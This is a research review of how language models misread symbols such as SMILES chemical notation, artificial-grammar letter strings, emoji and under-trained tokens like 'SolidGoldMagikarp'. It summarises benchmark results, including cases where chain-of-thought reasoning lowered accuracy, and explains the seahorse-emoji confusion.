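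Suppose a model names FC(Br)C(F)(F)F as 2-bromo-2-chloro-1,1,1-trifluoroethane, the systematic name for halothane. "Ethane" means two carbons joined by a single bond. The rest of the name puts three fluorines on carbon 1, and a bromine and a chlorine on carbon 2. In the original notation, that molecule is FC(F)(F)C(Cl)Br. The name is wrong because this molecule contains chlorine and the original doesn't.

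The correct name, 2-bromo-1,1,1,2-tetrafluoroethane, might convert back to FC(F)(F)C(F)Br. This string also looks different from the original, but only because it starts from the other carbon. Software that puts both strings in canonical form will find that they match, so the name passes.

A round-trip check converts a molecule's name back into notation and compares the result with the original, so the program doing the conversion has to be reliable. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4 the name ethyl 2-acetyl-3-aminobut-2-enoate, which is correct for CCOC(=O)C(C(C)=O)=C(C)N. GPT-4 converted it to CCOC(=O)C=C(C)C(=N)C, which has two oxygens instead of three. A round-trip check that used GPT-4 for this step would have rejected the correct name.

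A false name can also pass. A model that wrongly links FC(Br)C(F)(F)F to halothane might turn "halothane" back into that same string. OPSIN is a better check because it doesn't share the model's errors, but it can verify only the structure, not a claim such as "this is an anaesthetic".

### The same molecule in a different order

ChemIQ, a benchmark by Runcie and colleagues, has 816 short-answer questions, which the models had to answer without tools. One task was to name 100 drug-like molecules. Another was to count the bonds on the shortest path between two marked atoms, for 54 molecules. The models saw each molecule twice, once as its canonical string and once with the atoms in a random order. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with o3-mini at high reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro at its largest reasoning budget.

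| Model | Naming, canonical | Naming, random | Shortest path, canonical | Shortest path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| o3-mini | 29 | 28 | 88.9 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 33 | 72.2 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30 | 10 | 66.7 | 51.9 |

The three models that reason at length named some molecules correctly, while GPT-4o, which doesn't, named none. o3-mini also did better with more reasoning, naming 10% of the canonical strings correctly at low effort, 18% at medium and 29% at high. This makes sense because the task depends so heavily on rules. Even the best model still failed on more than half of the molecules.

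Reordering the atoms in a SMILES string doesn't change the molecule, so a model that fully understood SMILES would do equally well on both versions. In this test, a canonical string always begins with one of the marked atoms, so the position of the other is a good clue to the distance between them. Random order removes that clue, which explains the fall on the path question. Runcie and colleagues conclude that the models may rely partly on shortcuts like this instead of working out the whole structure.

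o3-mini named 29 of the 100 molecules correctly from one string and 28 from the other, but only 16 from both. It named 41 correctly from at least one string. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, it suggests a simple test for an unreliable name, which is to write the molecule in another order, ask again, and check whether the two names describe the same structure.

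Accuracy fell much further in a smaller test. Runcie and colleagues attached six different chemical groups to a benzene ring and asked o3-mini to name each resulting molecule. At high reasoning effort, it named 25 of 30 molecules correctly from canonical strings, but only 9 of 30 from random ones.

A model can correct a wrong name before it gives its final answer. In one reaction problem, o3-mini misnamed a molecule, then soon checked the name and corrected it, according to the summary of its reasoning. OpenAI publishes only summaries of this reasoning, so it is hard to know how often o3-mini makes such corrections.

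### Training models to read the notation

Jang, Kim and Ahn (2025) tested whether models could learn to read SMILES better in *Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing*. Their dataset, CLEANMOL, covers five tasks with definite answers that software can generate. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250,000 examples and tested it on 10,000 other molecules. GPT-4o received five examples in its prompt and no extra training.

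| Task | GPT-4o | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a given chemical group is present | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| Count rings of a given size | 59.6% | 87.1% |
| Measure the longest carbon chain outside rings | 28.6% | 98.5% |
| Rewrite a string in canonical form | 10.8% | 94.6% |
| Join two fragments into one molecule | 19.3% | 90.1% |

GPT-4o did best on the only yes-or-no task, where guessing would get about half the answers right. It did worst at rewriting strings in canonical form, which requires keeping the molecule the same while changing the order in which its atoms are listed.

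The small model's scores show that a language model can learn these skills from suitable examples, but including chemistry in the training text doesn't seem to be enough. Galactica, an older model trained on scientific text and molecular data, scored 50.0% on the yes-or-no task and 7.3% on counting rings.

### Descriptions built from computed structure

Alternatively, software can work out the structure and give the model the result. In an earlier paper, *Structural Reasoning Improves Molecular Understanding of LLM*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2024) compiled six kinds of fact about each molecule: its formula, longest carbon chain, aromatic rings (stable rings such as benzene), other rings, functional groups and chirality (whether the molecule differs from its mirror image).

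Jang and colleagues first tested whether models could work out facts about a molecule's structure themselves. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B both did best at counting aromatic rings, but even at this GPT-4o was right only about 50% of the time and Llama 3 8B about 75%. The researchers therefore considered it ineffective to ask a model to describe the structure before answering, and computed the facts with RDKit, a standard chemistry program, instead.

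With these facts added, models wrote better descriptions of molecules. For Llama 3, without extra training, a score for overlap with the reference text rose from 0.211 to 0.259 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that correct structural facts can help, but not how much harm the model's own wrong facts would have done. *Back to Basics* (2026) makes the stronger claim that higher-level reasoning about molecules is inherently unreliable when a model misperceives their structure, though a single answer can still be right, as with "halothane".

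Cai and colleagues extended OPSIN to record how the parts of a molecule fit together, and gave this record to GPT-5.2 along with the molecule's SMILES string and IUPAC name. GPT-5.2 then wrote a plain-language description detailed enough for a reader to rebuild the molecule. The resulting dataset, MolLangData, has 163,111 descriptions averaging 261 words.

They checked 2,000 of these descriptions by having three language models try to rebuild each molecule from its description alone. A description passed if all three succeeded, and 1,256 passed. Human experts then examined the other 744 and found only 28 that were wrong, so the models' check had rejected 716 correct descriptions. This brought the total judged correct to 1,972, or 98.6%. The check seems to let few errors through, since experts examined 200 of the descriptions that had passed and found no mistakes.

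Cai and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write descriptions without the computed record. Of the 1,871 descriptions that passed a simple check on the number of atoms, 94.1% were correct, compared with 98.6% when it had the record. For the molecules with the most complicated rings, the figures were 82.6% and 96.2%. These errors are far rarer than GPT-4's naming errors, but the tasks are different. GPT-5.2 was also given the correct IUPAC name, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would invent a name from the string alone.

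Language models have become much more reliable at rebuilding molecules from their descriptions. On 200 descriptions written by experts, GPT-5 (August 2025) rebuilt 38.5% of the molecules exactly, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) rebuilt 93.5%. A language model could now do this for many descriptions that are too informal for OPSIN to read, although it might make the same mistakes as the describer.

### Do accurate descriptions lead to better answers?

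Cai and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions helped GPT-5 answer questions about molecules. GPT-5 received either the SMILES string or the description, but not both. On ten simple tasks, such as finding benzene rings, its average accuracy was 96.3% with SMILES strings and 98.5% with descriptions. The largest gain was in identifying atoms shared by two or more rings, where accuracy rose from 83.0% to 93.5%. Accuracy fell on one task, recognising a sulphur-containing ring called thiophene, from 100% to 98.5%.

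They then tried two harder tasks, each on three different splits of the data. On BACE, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.9%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across the splits in both cases. On ESOL, where the task is to predict how well a substance dissolves in water, the typical error fell from 0.844 to 0.743. ESOL uses a logarithmic scale, so GPT-5's estimates went from being typically off by a factor of about 7 to about 5.5. The ESOL results with descriptions varied more between splits (standard deviation 0.073).

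These gains are more convincing than GPT-4's on BBBP, because the descriptions came from a process with a measured error rate and ESOL has no "yes" answer that a model could start giving more often. They are also modest. GPT-5 already reasons about the structure when given only SMILES, so it has less to gain from a description than GPT-4 did.

The computed structure may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-5.2, a stronger model than GPT-5, wrote the descriptions and may have done some of the chemical interpretation itself. A fairer test of the risk would have GPT-5 describe each molecule from the SMILES string alone and use OPSIN to sort the resulting names into right and wrong. It would then compare GPT-5's answers with and without the wrong names.

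## Letter strings that models sort better without reasoning in words

A computer produces a string like FDMQUQC at random from a set of rules, so the string has no meaning and, unlike a molecule, no correct name for a model to recall. A model can only compare it with other strings from the same rules and judge whether it fits. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025), most models judged such strings better when they answered immediately than when they first reasoned in words.

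Wang and colleagues had warned that describing symbols could worsen a model's understanding of them when it could have handled them directly. These strings are a good test of that idea because chain-of-thought makes the model describe them, and its direct answers show how well it does without a description.

### Rules that produce strings

A finite-state grammar is a map of points joined by one-way arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A string belongs to the grammar if following the arrows from start to finish can spell it. Here is a tiny example:

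- From the start, T leads to point 1.
- From point 1, P leads back to point 1 and V leads to point 2.
- From point 2, X leads back to point 1 and S leads to the finish.

This grammar produces TVS, TPVS, TPPVS and TVXVS, among others. It can't produce TPXS, because the route is still at point 1 after the P, and no arrow from there carries an X. A solver without the map can still reject TPXS because it contains the pair PX, and in valid strings P is followed only by P or V.

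Liu and colleagues generated 100 random grammars with six points each, counting the start and finish. For each grammar, a model saw 15 valid strings of up to eight letters and then judged 44 new ones, each in a separate question. Half of the new strings were valid. The researchers made the other half by changing one letter of a valid string and checking that the result was invalid. That gave 4,400 problems, on which guessing would score 50%. Pairs of letters are a strong clue in these grammars but don't always show whether a string is valid, because the same letter can appear on several arrows.

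The model had to answer only "Yes" or "No" under one prompt and reason before answering under the other. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Direct answer | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 |
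| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that didn't get worse with reasoning, but even then it scored below the older Claude 3 Opus answering directly. The smaller Llama models lost only about two points, but their scores were already close to chance.

The largest gap on these strings is between two models. On a subset of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7%. The two models may differ in many ways besides reasoning, so it is better to compare GPT-4o with itself. On 440 problems from ten grammars, apparently the same subset, its score fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned in words first (chain-of-thought). The subset must have been unusually easy to answer directly, since GPT-4o scored only 87.5% on the full set.

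Liu and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. With tree-of-thought, GPT-4o wrote five separate lines of reasoning and then voted on the best, which raised its score on the subset only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Telling it to look for pairs of neighbouring letters brought the score to 68.4%. The researchers compared that result with GPT-4o's scores on the full set, which were 64.4% with reasoning and 87.5% for direct answers, but they had tested the hint on the easier subset. On that subset, GPT-4o with the hint still scored about 25 points lower than when it answered directly.

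Reasoning also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on simpler grammars, until they became trivial. On grammars with five points, it scored 88.6% when answering directly and 76.6% with reasoning. With four points, it scored 83.7% and 66.5%. With three points, it got everything right both ways.

### A wrong answer, letter by letter

The appendix includes one example of GPT-4o's reasoning, about the new string DGBDQC, which belongs to the grammar. GPT-4o first stated that all the example strings have seven letters, but only six of the fifteen do, while five have six letters and four have five. It then correctly counted six letters in DGBDQC and rejected the string because it lacked a seventh.

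GPT-4o also listed the letters that can come third and left out B, although one of the examples is DGBDC. A few lines later it accepted the B in DGBDQC as valid, which contradicted its own list.

The examples contained plenty of evidence that the right answer was yes. DGBDQC is DGBDC with a Q inserted, and all five of its letter pairs (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) appear in the fifteen strings. A model that judged by resemblance or by letter pairs would have answered yes.

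Wang and colleagues predicted this kind of harm. GPT-4o wrote a false description of the symbols and then relied on it. Concatenation is supposed to prevent this, but GPT-4o didn't check its description against the original strings, even though they were in the prompt throughout.

But this is only one example, and Liu and colleagues picked it to illustrate a failure. They don't say whether GPT-4o got this string right when it answered directly, or count how many wrong answers relied on a false statement. Counting these would be fairly easy, because code can check any claim about a string's length or letters.

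### The same effect in people

Liu and colleagues took their tasks from psychology experiments in which thinking in words made people do worse. The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced artificial grammars in the 1960s. People who have studied strings from such a grammar can sort new strings better than chance, but usually can't explain how.

Reber thought that people learned the grammar's rules without being aware of it. Later researchers proposed that people learn only permitted pairs and triples of letters, or frequent chunks, as *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019) recounts. Some experiments found that people sorted strings less well if they had to look for rules or put their knowledge into words, but others didn't find this.

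In a related effect called verbal overshadowing, describing something makes it harder to recognise. In the classic 1990 experiment, people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. After a 20-minute distraction, some spent five minutes describing the robber's face while the rest did something else. Then 38% of those who had described the face picked the robber out of eight similar faces, compared with 64% of the others. The usual explanation is that words like "short brown hair" fit many faces and crowd out the details that tell them apart.

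The effect depends on when people describe the face. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a repeat of the experiment in 31 laboratories found that describing the face right after the video lowered correct identifications by only four percentage points. When people described it after the original delay, the effect was close to its original size.

Liu and colleagues also tested face recognition in models that can read images. Each model saw one face and had to find the same person among five computer-generated faces that all fitted the same description. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% with chain-of-thought. The other five models also did worse, though one of those drops could easily be due to chance.

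In a follow-up test, the researchers gave GPT-4o 100 easier problems in which the five faces had different descriptions, so words should have been enough to tell them apart. Reasoning still lowered its accuracy from 61% to 32%. This casts doubt on the usual explanation that reasoning hurts because words are too coarse, since it should then have hurt less on these problems.

The parallel with people also has limits, because reasoning didn't consistently hurt models on three other tasks that thinking in words makes people worse at. On one set of questions for one of these tasks, spotting contradictions between statements, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score from about 53% to 94%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen far more formal logic than the people in the original study.

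### False statements or just more text

Chain-of-thought could lower scores even if everything the model wrote were true, because it puts a block of text between the examples and the answer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Curse of CoT* by giving 16 models nine sets of problems that require working out a pattern from examples. On average, the models scored 5.1 percentage points higher when they answered directly than when they used chain-of-thought.

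They then had six models write irrelevant text, either Shakespeare sonnets or a countdown from a number such as 200, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. Sonnets contain no false claims about the puzzle, so false descriptions can't be the only cause of the drop.

The content of the reasoning also seems to do harm, though it could be distracting rather than false. On two of the problem sets, models did better after filler than after their own reasoning, even when the filler was longer. In another test, the researchers moved the model's reasoning in front of the examples, so that it no longer separated them from the answer. Scores rose substantially but stayed below those of direct answers.

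Models often state a wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, a task of translating invented words into other invented words, chain-of-thought gave the right answer 16.7% of the time. When the researchers tested stating the rule and applying it as separate steps, models got both right only 5.3% of the time. Many of the right answers must have come with a wrong rule.

In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the task was to keep only the numbers that come after the first zero in a list. Llama 3.1 405B described a different rule, about numbers larger than the ones that follow them, and wrote a program for it. For the list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93, that program returns 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model itself gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93.

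The model had apparently picked up the pattern without being able to state it. A finding in *MIRAGE* (2024) may explain why. Models rarely rely on the rule they have stated, the paper reports, and often do well by comparing a new case with similar examples. That method would suit the letter strings, since DGBDQC closely resembles DGBDC. A model that compares examples can also ignore a false description, so the description doesn't always spoil the answer.

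Reasoning can also lead a model to rely on whichever clue is easiest to put into words. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes. They went through the same list up to 15 times, with feedback after each guess. A phrase such as "drives in jungles" pointed to the right class for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, a meaningless string like G51XVQ, so a model could look up the class previously given for that plate.

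Answering directly, GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get all ten right. With chain-of-thought it needed 12.5, and often it never got past about eight out of ten, the score the phrase alone would give.

A hint did close the gap on the vehicle task. When prompted to focus on the plate and look for an earlier match, GPT-4o sorted every vehicle correctly by the second pass with either method. The model could use raw symbols in its written reasoning once the prompt identified which ones mattered. The hint about letter pairs may have helped less because matching a plate takes one comparison, while checking a string means looking for up to seven pairs in fifteen examples.

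### Newer reasoning models

All the models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024 and are now far behind the best. Later tests have had mixed results, and most of them differ from the original experiments in important ways.

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) compared GPT-4o with o3-mini at low reasoning effort on two finite-state grammars. Unlike in the original test, the models were told after each answer whether it was right. Both improved with practice, and GPT-4o was generally more accurate. The evidence for that difference was moderate, with the results 4.6 times as likely if the models differed as if they didn't.

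The gap was wider in their test with short sentences of invented words and no feedback. Half of the sentences were valid. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the valid ones and none of the invalid ones, so it scored about 80%. o3-mini rejected nearly everything and scored close to 50%. When asked afterwards how it had decided, it often replied that a sentence had to match one of the examples exactly. This failure differs from miscounting letters because the model adopted a rule that was much too strict rather than misreading the examples.

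o3-mini did better at a third task, learning plural endings for invented nouns. It used the regular ending about as often as human adults did, while GPT-4o used it much less and never correctly identified it when asked.

Other comparisons from 2025 also mix up the effect of reasoning with the effects of other differences between models. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, had models work out hidden rules from records of games. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. But this test used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Zheng and colleagues' full-size R1 averaged 26.8% on three sets of pattern problems, almost the same as the 26.5% V3 averaged when answering directly.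 R1 was better on two of the sets and worse on the third.

If reasoning interfered with statistical associations in general, it should also change how models associate words. Apsel and Jones (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They scored how strongly models paired words with social stereotypes, from 0 for no bias to 1 for complete bias. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18 but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Reasoning had no similar effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone that "cause" picks up from phrases like "cause damage". This is evidence against a general effect, though word associations are very different from letter strings.

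Some models from 2026 allow a cleaner comparison because users can switch their extended reasoning, or "thinking", on and off. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as finding the longest string. With one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without thinking and 81.9% with it, while thinking did not change Gemma4-31B's score. The paper attributes Qwen's drop to variation in answer format, so the model may have lost points for how it wrote its answers rather than for misreading the strings.

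*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models work out features of a language from enciphered text. Turning thinking on made the output 5 to 14 times longer but barely changed accuracy. Qwen3.6 scored 62.2% with thinking and 63.6% without, and Gemma 4 scored 64.4% both ways. Both models still reasoned step by step in their ordinary output when thinking was off, so the comparison doesn't show how well they do when they answer directly.

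Thinking can help a lot on symbol grids. *PotARCin* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 37.6% of tasks in full with thinking and 21.8% without. Of the five kinds of question, its score without thinking fell least on classification, from 71.5% to 62.0%, and most on editing, from 88.2% to 65.5%. Editing a grid correctly takes several exact steps, so writing them out probably helps more with editing than with judging whether a string looks like its neighbours.

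## Emoji and tokens the model has rarely seen

Unlike a random letter string, an emoji has an official name. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of these names, so anyone can check a description against it. But a model without access to the list has to remember the meaning or guess.

### Common emoji

Wang and colleagues tested their symbol-to-language method on 150 emoji. Models rated each emoji from 0 to 1 on eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. The researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings for each emotion, multiplied it by 100, and averaged over the eight emotions. A score of 100 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.

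| Model | Raw emoji | With model-made descriptions | With Unicode names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.4 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 70.6 | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.0 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 14.6 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| OpenChat-7B | 20.9 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| OpenChat-7B, chain-of-thought | 30.5 | 44.7 | 38.0 |

GPT-4's own descriptions helped almost as much as the official names. Without chain-of-thought, they raised its score on all eight emotions, so this result shows no sign of the harm that Wang and colleagues warned about. But the gain was small and depended on the conversion prompt. With the prompt "Provide a textual description of the emoji", the average score was 72.9, half a point above the score with the raw emoji.

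Wang and colleagues suggest that descriptions help because they share words with the question, as when "angry face" matches "anger". If so, a slightly wrong name can work just as well. In one of their illustrations, a model describes an emoji as "angry face", which is the official name of a different emoji. The correct Unicode name is "enraged face", but the mix-up hardly matters for a rating of anger. The preprint contains a similar error, giving "crying face" as the dictionary's name for U+1F62D instead of "loudly crying face".

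The paper's example of a success is the emoji of a hand pointing right. Given only the emoji, GPT-4 rated the emoji's surprise at 0.70, while people rated it at 0.03. With the name "backhand index pointing right" added, GPT-4 lowered its surprise rating to 0.20. Its anticipation rating fell from 0.60 to 0.20, close to the human rating of 0.25. Over all eight emotions, its average error fell from 0.20 to 0.08. GPT-4 had presumably seen this common emoji many times, so the name may have helped it use what it had already learned.

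GPT-3.5's results with chain-of-thought suggest the same thing. It scored 14.6 when reasoning from the raw emoji but 57.8 with its own descriptions of them, so it could evidently describe them well enough. Wang and colleagues don't explain the low score, which could come partly from badly formatted answers.

A few of the results for single emotions look more like harm. GPT-3.5's score for anticipation fell from 21.4 to 15.6 with its own descriptions and rose to 26.9 with the official names, as one would expect if its descriptions were misleading. But for surprise, it scored much higher with its own descriptions (48.3) than with the official names (28.5). OpenChat-7B's score for surprise fell from 22.1 to 1.0 with its own descriptions and to 2.3 with the official names. False descriptions can't explain the fall with the official names, so they may not explain the fall with the model's own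 descriptions either.

The main weakness of this test is that it covered the 150 most frequently used emoji, which models are most likely to know. It therefore provides little evidence about how models describe emoji they have rarely or never seen.

### Emoji newer than the model

New emoji appear regularly. According to the Taiwanese news report *9款全新Emoji曝光！碎裂笑臉、酸黃瓜都來了 最快秋季正式登場* (ETtoday, 2026), Unicode scheduled version 18 of its standard for September 15, 2026, with nine new emoji: a cracking face, a meteor, a monarch butterfly, a pickle, a lighthouse, an eraser, a net, and thumbs pointing left and right.

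A model trained before these emoji came into use would probably still recognise them as emoji, because most emoji start with the same two bytes in UTF-8, F0 9F, and differ only in the last two. Recognising the type of symbol but not the specific one makes it easy for the model to guess confidently. In a friendly message, for example, it might guess "a smiling face".

The cracking face would be an especially good test. ETtoday reports that Unicode's technical committee first approved a squinting face and replaced it with the cracking face early in 2026. A model that had read only about the original plan could give an outdated description. The new design is meant to show someone who keeps smiling while falling apart inside, so a model that described it simply as a smile would get the emotion wrong.

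The same emoji can look different on different platforms, despite having one official name. The comet emoji is a blue object on some and a burning fireball on others, which is one reason Unicode added a separate meteor. A description based on the picture can therefore be true on only some phones.

Wang and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat with emoji released after a model's training text ends. Researchers could ask the model to describe the emoji, check the descriptions against the official names, and compare the model's emotion ratings with and without the wrong descriptions. The model would need to have no web access, since a search would make this a test of the search results.

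### Tokens that training left out

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes the best-known under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but barely appeared in its training data. Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the tokens of OpenAI's early GPT models into clusters with similar embeddings. When they looked for the token nearest the centre of each cluster, the same odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a space in front), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these were close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

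Web searches turned up little about the strings, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about them, but it couldn't repeat them. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan" it wrote "182", and for " guiActiveUn" it wrote "reception".

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked an older model, GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat every token, and it repeated the vast majority correctly. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained. They judged about 241 of these to be "merely confused", mostly fragments of words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". They judged the other 133 or so to be "truly weird".

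GPT-3's replies to the weird tokens included evasions such as "I can't hear you", insults, and strings spelled out with the wrong letters. Some replies gave unrequested definitions. When asked to repeat " externalTo", the model replied that "SpaceEngineers" means "to make a sound like a frog". Space Engineers is a video game. When asked to repeat "PsyNetMessage", it stated that a row of question marks and hyphens was a word for a member of the clergy. In both replies, the model replaced the string with a different weird token and invented a meaning for that token.

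Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that the developers had built the list of tokens from one collection of web text and trained the models on a more carefully selected one. A string common in the first collection would get its own token, but if it hardly appeared in the second, the model would have almost no chance to learn what to do with it.

Readers who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* on the forum LessWrong traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit group whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are usernames from the group's leaderboard. Some members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number. Such comments would be obvious candidates for removal from training text, which fits the proposed cause, although nobody outside OpenAI could check the original data.

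The usernames may have appeared at least occasionally in the training data. One commenter noticed that ChatGPT sometimes treated them as numbers, as in the reply "182", and suggested that the model had seen them surrounded by numbers. If so, "182" is a poor description based on a little evidence rather than a random one.

Training can explain why models fail even to repeat these tokens. It adjusts a token's embedding mainly when the token appears in the text, so an absent token keeps more or less arbitrary values. The rest of the network still processes those values as if they were meaningful, so the model misreads the token when a user types it. Training also makes the model less likely to produce tokens that never appear in the text.

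Another reader asked ChatGPT what a three-character Japanese string meant, and ChatGPT replied that the question didn't contain enough information. When the reader asked it to repeat the question, it wrote "What is?", without the string. The model seems to have missed the string altogether, although its first reply looks like a sensible refusal to guess.

Spelling "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a capital K prevents the tokenizer from using the rare token, so the model receives several more familiar pieces instead. When one commenter asked what would have happened if Paul Revere had shouted "two if by SolidGoldMagiKarp", ChatGPT sensibly replied that this would have added fantasy or humour. But OpenAI had also changed ChatGPT by February 14, 2023, soon after the discovery, so this one reply doesn't prove that the spelling made the difference.

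Concatenation doesn't help with these tokens, because the model can't read the raw symbol either. Repeating the question isn't a reliable check, since ChatGPT repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, "distribute". A better check is to ask the model to copy the symbol exactly. If it can't, its description of the symbol can't be trusted. A correct copy is only weak evidence that the description is right, because a model can copy familiar letters without knowing what they mean together.

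### Finding such tokens automatically

*Fishing for Magikarp* replaced this trial and error with a systematic search. The search first converts each token to text and back, because a token that doesn't come back can't reach the model through ordinary text. Among the remaining tokens, it looks for unusual values in the model's weights, such as embeddings that resemble those of tokens known to be unused. It then prompts the model to repeat the tokens it has flagged, and counts a token as under-trained if the model hardly ever produces it.

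The search typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a model's tokens were under-trained, or 100 to 1,000 tokens in a list of 100,000. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o also hallucinated on many such tokens. Command R, a 2024 model from Cohere, had over 1,400 emoji tokens that were untrained, meaning the model had learned nothing about them.

A later review in the LessWrong comments notes that newer models mostly or entirely lack the SolidGoldMagikarp problem. But the search for anomalous tokens has continued in newer models. The writer Gwern Branwen's *‘LM tokenization’ directory* lists a 2025 work by Henry, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 & Deep-Seek-R1*.

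### The seahorse emoji that doesn't exist

There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 many users noticed that ChatGPT gave confused answers when they asked whether one existed. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a long reply that switched between yes and no and offered various other emoji. Futurism reported failures by ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

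In the other cases, the model was given a symbol to describe. Here the user supplied the description, "seahorse emoji", and the model had to find the symbol. Its mistake was about which symbols exist, so this is not an example of the harm that Wang and colleagues warned about. It does show that a model can be confidently wrong about a catalogue that anyone can look up.

In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), Theia Vogel investigated why language models treat a nonexistent seahorse emoji as real. Vogel, as quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025), offers two possible reasons. Models may have picked up the mistake from the writing of the many people who wrongly remember such an emoji, or they may have generalised from the many other sea animals that do have emoji. Unicode also rejected a proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018, which might have left misleading traces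 in the training text. None of this establishes which reason is right.

The strange replies have a more detailed explanation, which *Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits to Brian Huang. Before a model writes a token, its network produces a row of numbers, h, that represents what should come next. Each token i in the list has an output row of its own, u. The last step multiplies the two rows number by number and adds up the results:

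score of token i = h · u(i)

The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it. For "hello", the network produces an h that closely matches the output row for "hello". For a seahorse emoji, it produces an h that is something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no token's output row matches that combination.

Suppose each vector has only three numbers, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". Let h be (1, 1, 2), with extra weight on "emoji" because the model has just written that an emoji will follow. A seahorse emoji with the row (1, 1, 1) would get the highest score, 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but it doesn't exist. A fish emoji at (1, 0, 1) and a horse emoji at (0, 1, 1) both score 3, and a thumbs-up at (0, 0, 1) scores 2, so the model writes a fish or a horse. Real models use thousands of numbers, and some emoji take several tokens, but the principle is the same.

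The last step always gives some token the highest score, even when no token fits well. The model can respond to the mistake only once the fish is part of the reply it is processing. It may then apologise and try again, with the same result, which explains the loops. Vogel's evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies this last step to the network's earlier layers to show which token each layer would predict.

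This account explains why a model that already expects a seahorse emoji writes the wrong one. It doesn't explain the expectation, for which there are only Vogel's two suggestions. It also doesn't apply directly to a false description in words. A model that misreads COC as ethanol has tokens for "ethanol", so the output step would not reveal the mistake.

Heise online found that in 2025 Google's Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered that the emoji didn't exist, and also mentioned the blog post on the phenomenon. They may have looked this up, in which case their answers are little evidence of what the models had learned in training.

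There is little later evidence. The software company Opper asked several models at once whether a seahorse emoji exists and published one answer from each. In Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no, while Grok 4.20 answered yes. In another round, GPT-5 answered that users could find the emoji by searching their keyboards. In Opper's *is there a sea horse emoji*, where the prompt also asked for the emoji itself, GPT-5 correctly answered no and suggested a wave followed by a horse. Single answers are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models have since replaced all of these. GPT-5's two answers suggest that it had only partly learned the fact, so the wording or chance could decide which answer a user received.

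Grok falsely claimed that Unicode had added a seahorse emoji in 2017 and gave a specific code for it. If a program inserted that code into a message, the reader would see some other character or an empty box.

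## Terms that do not exist and words too new to know

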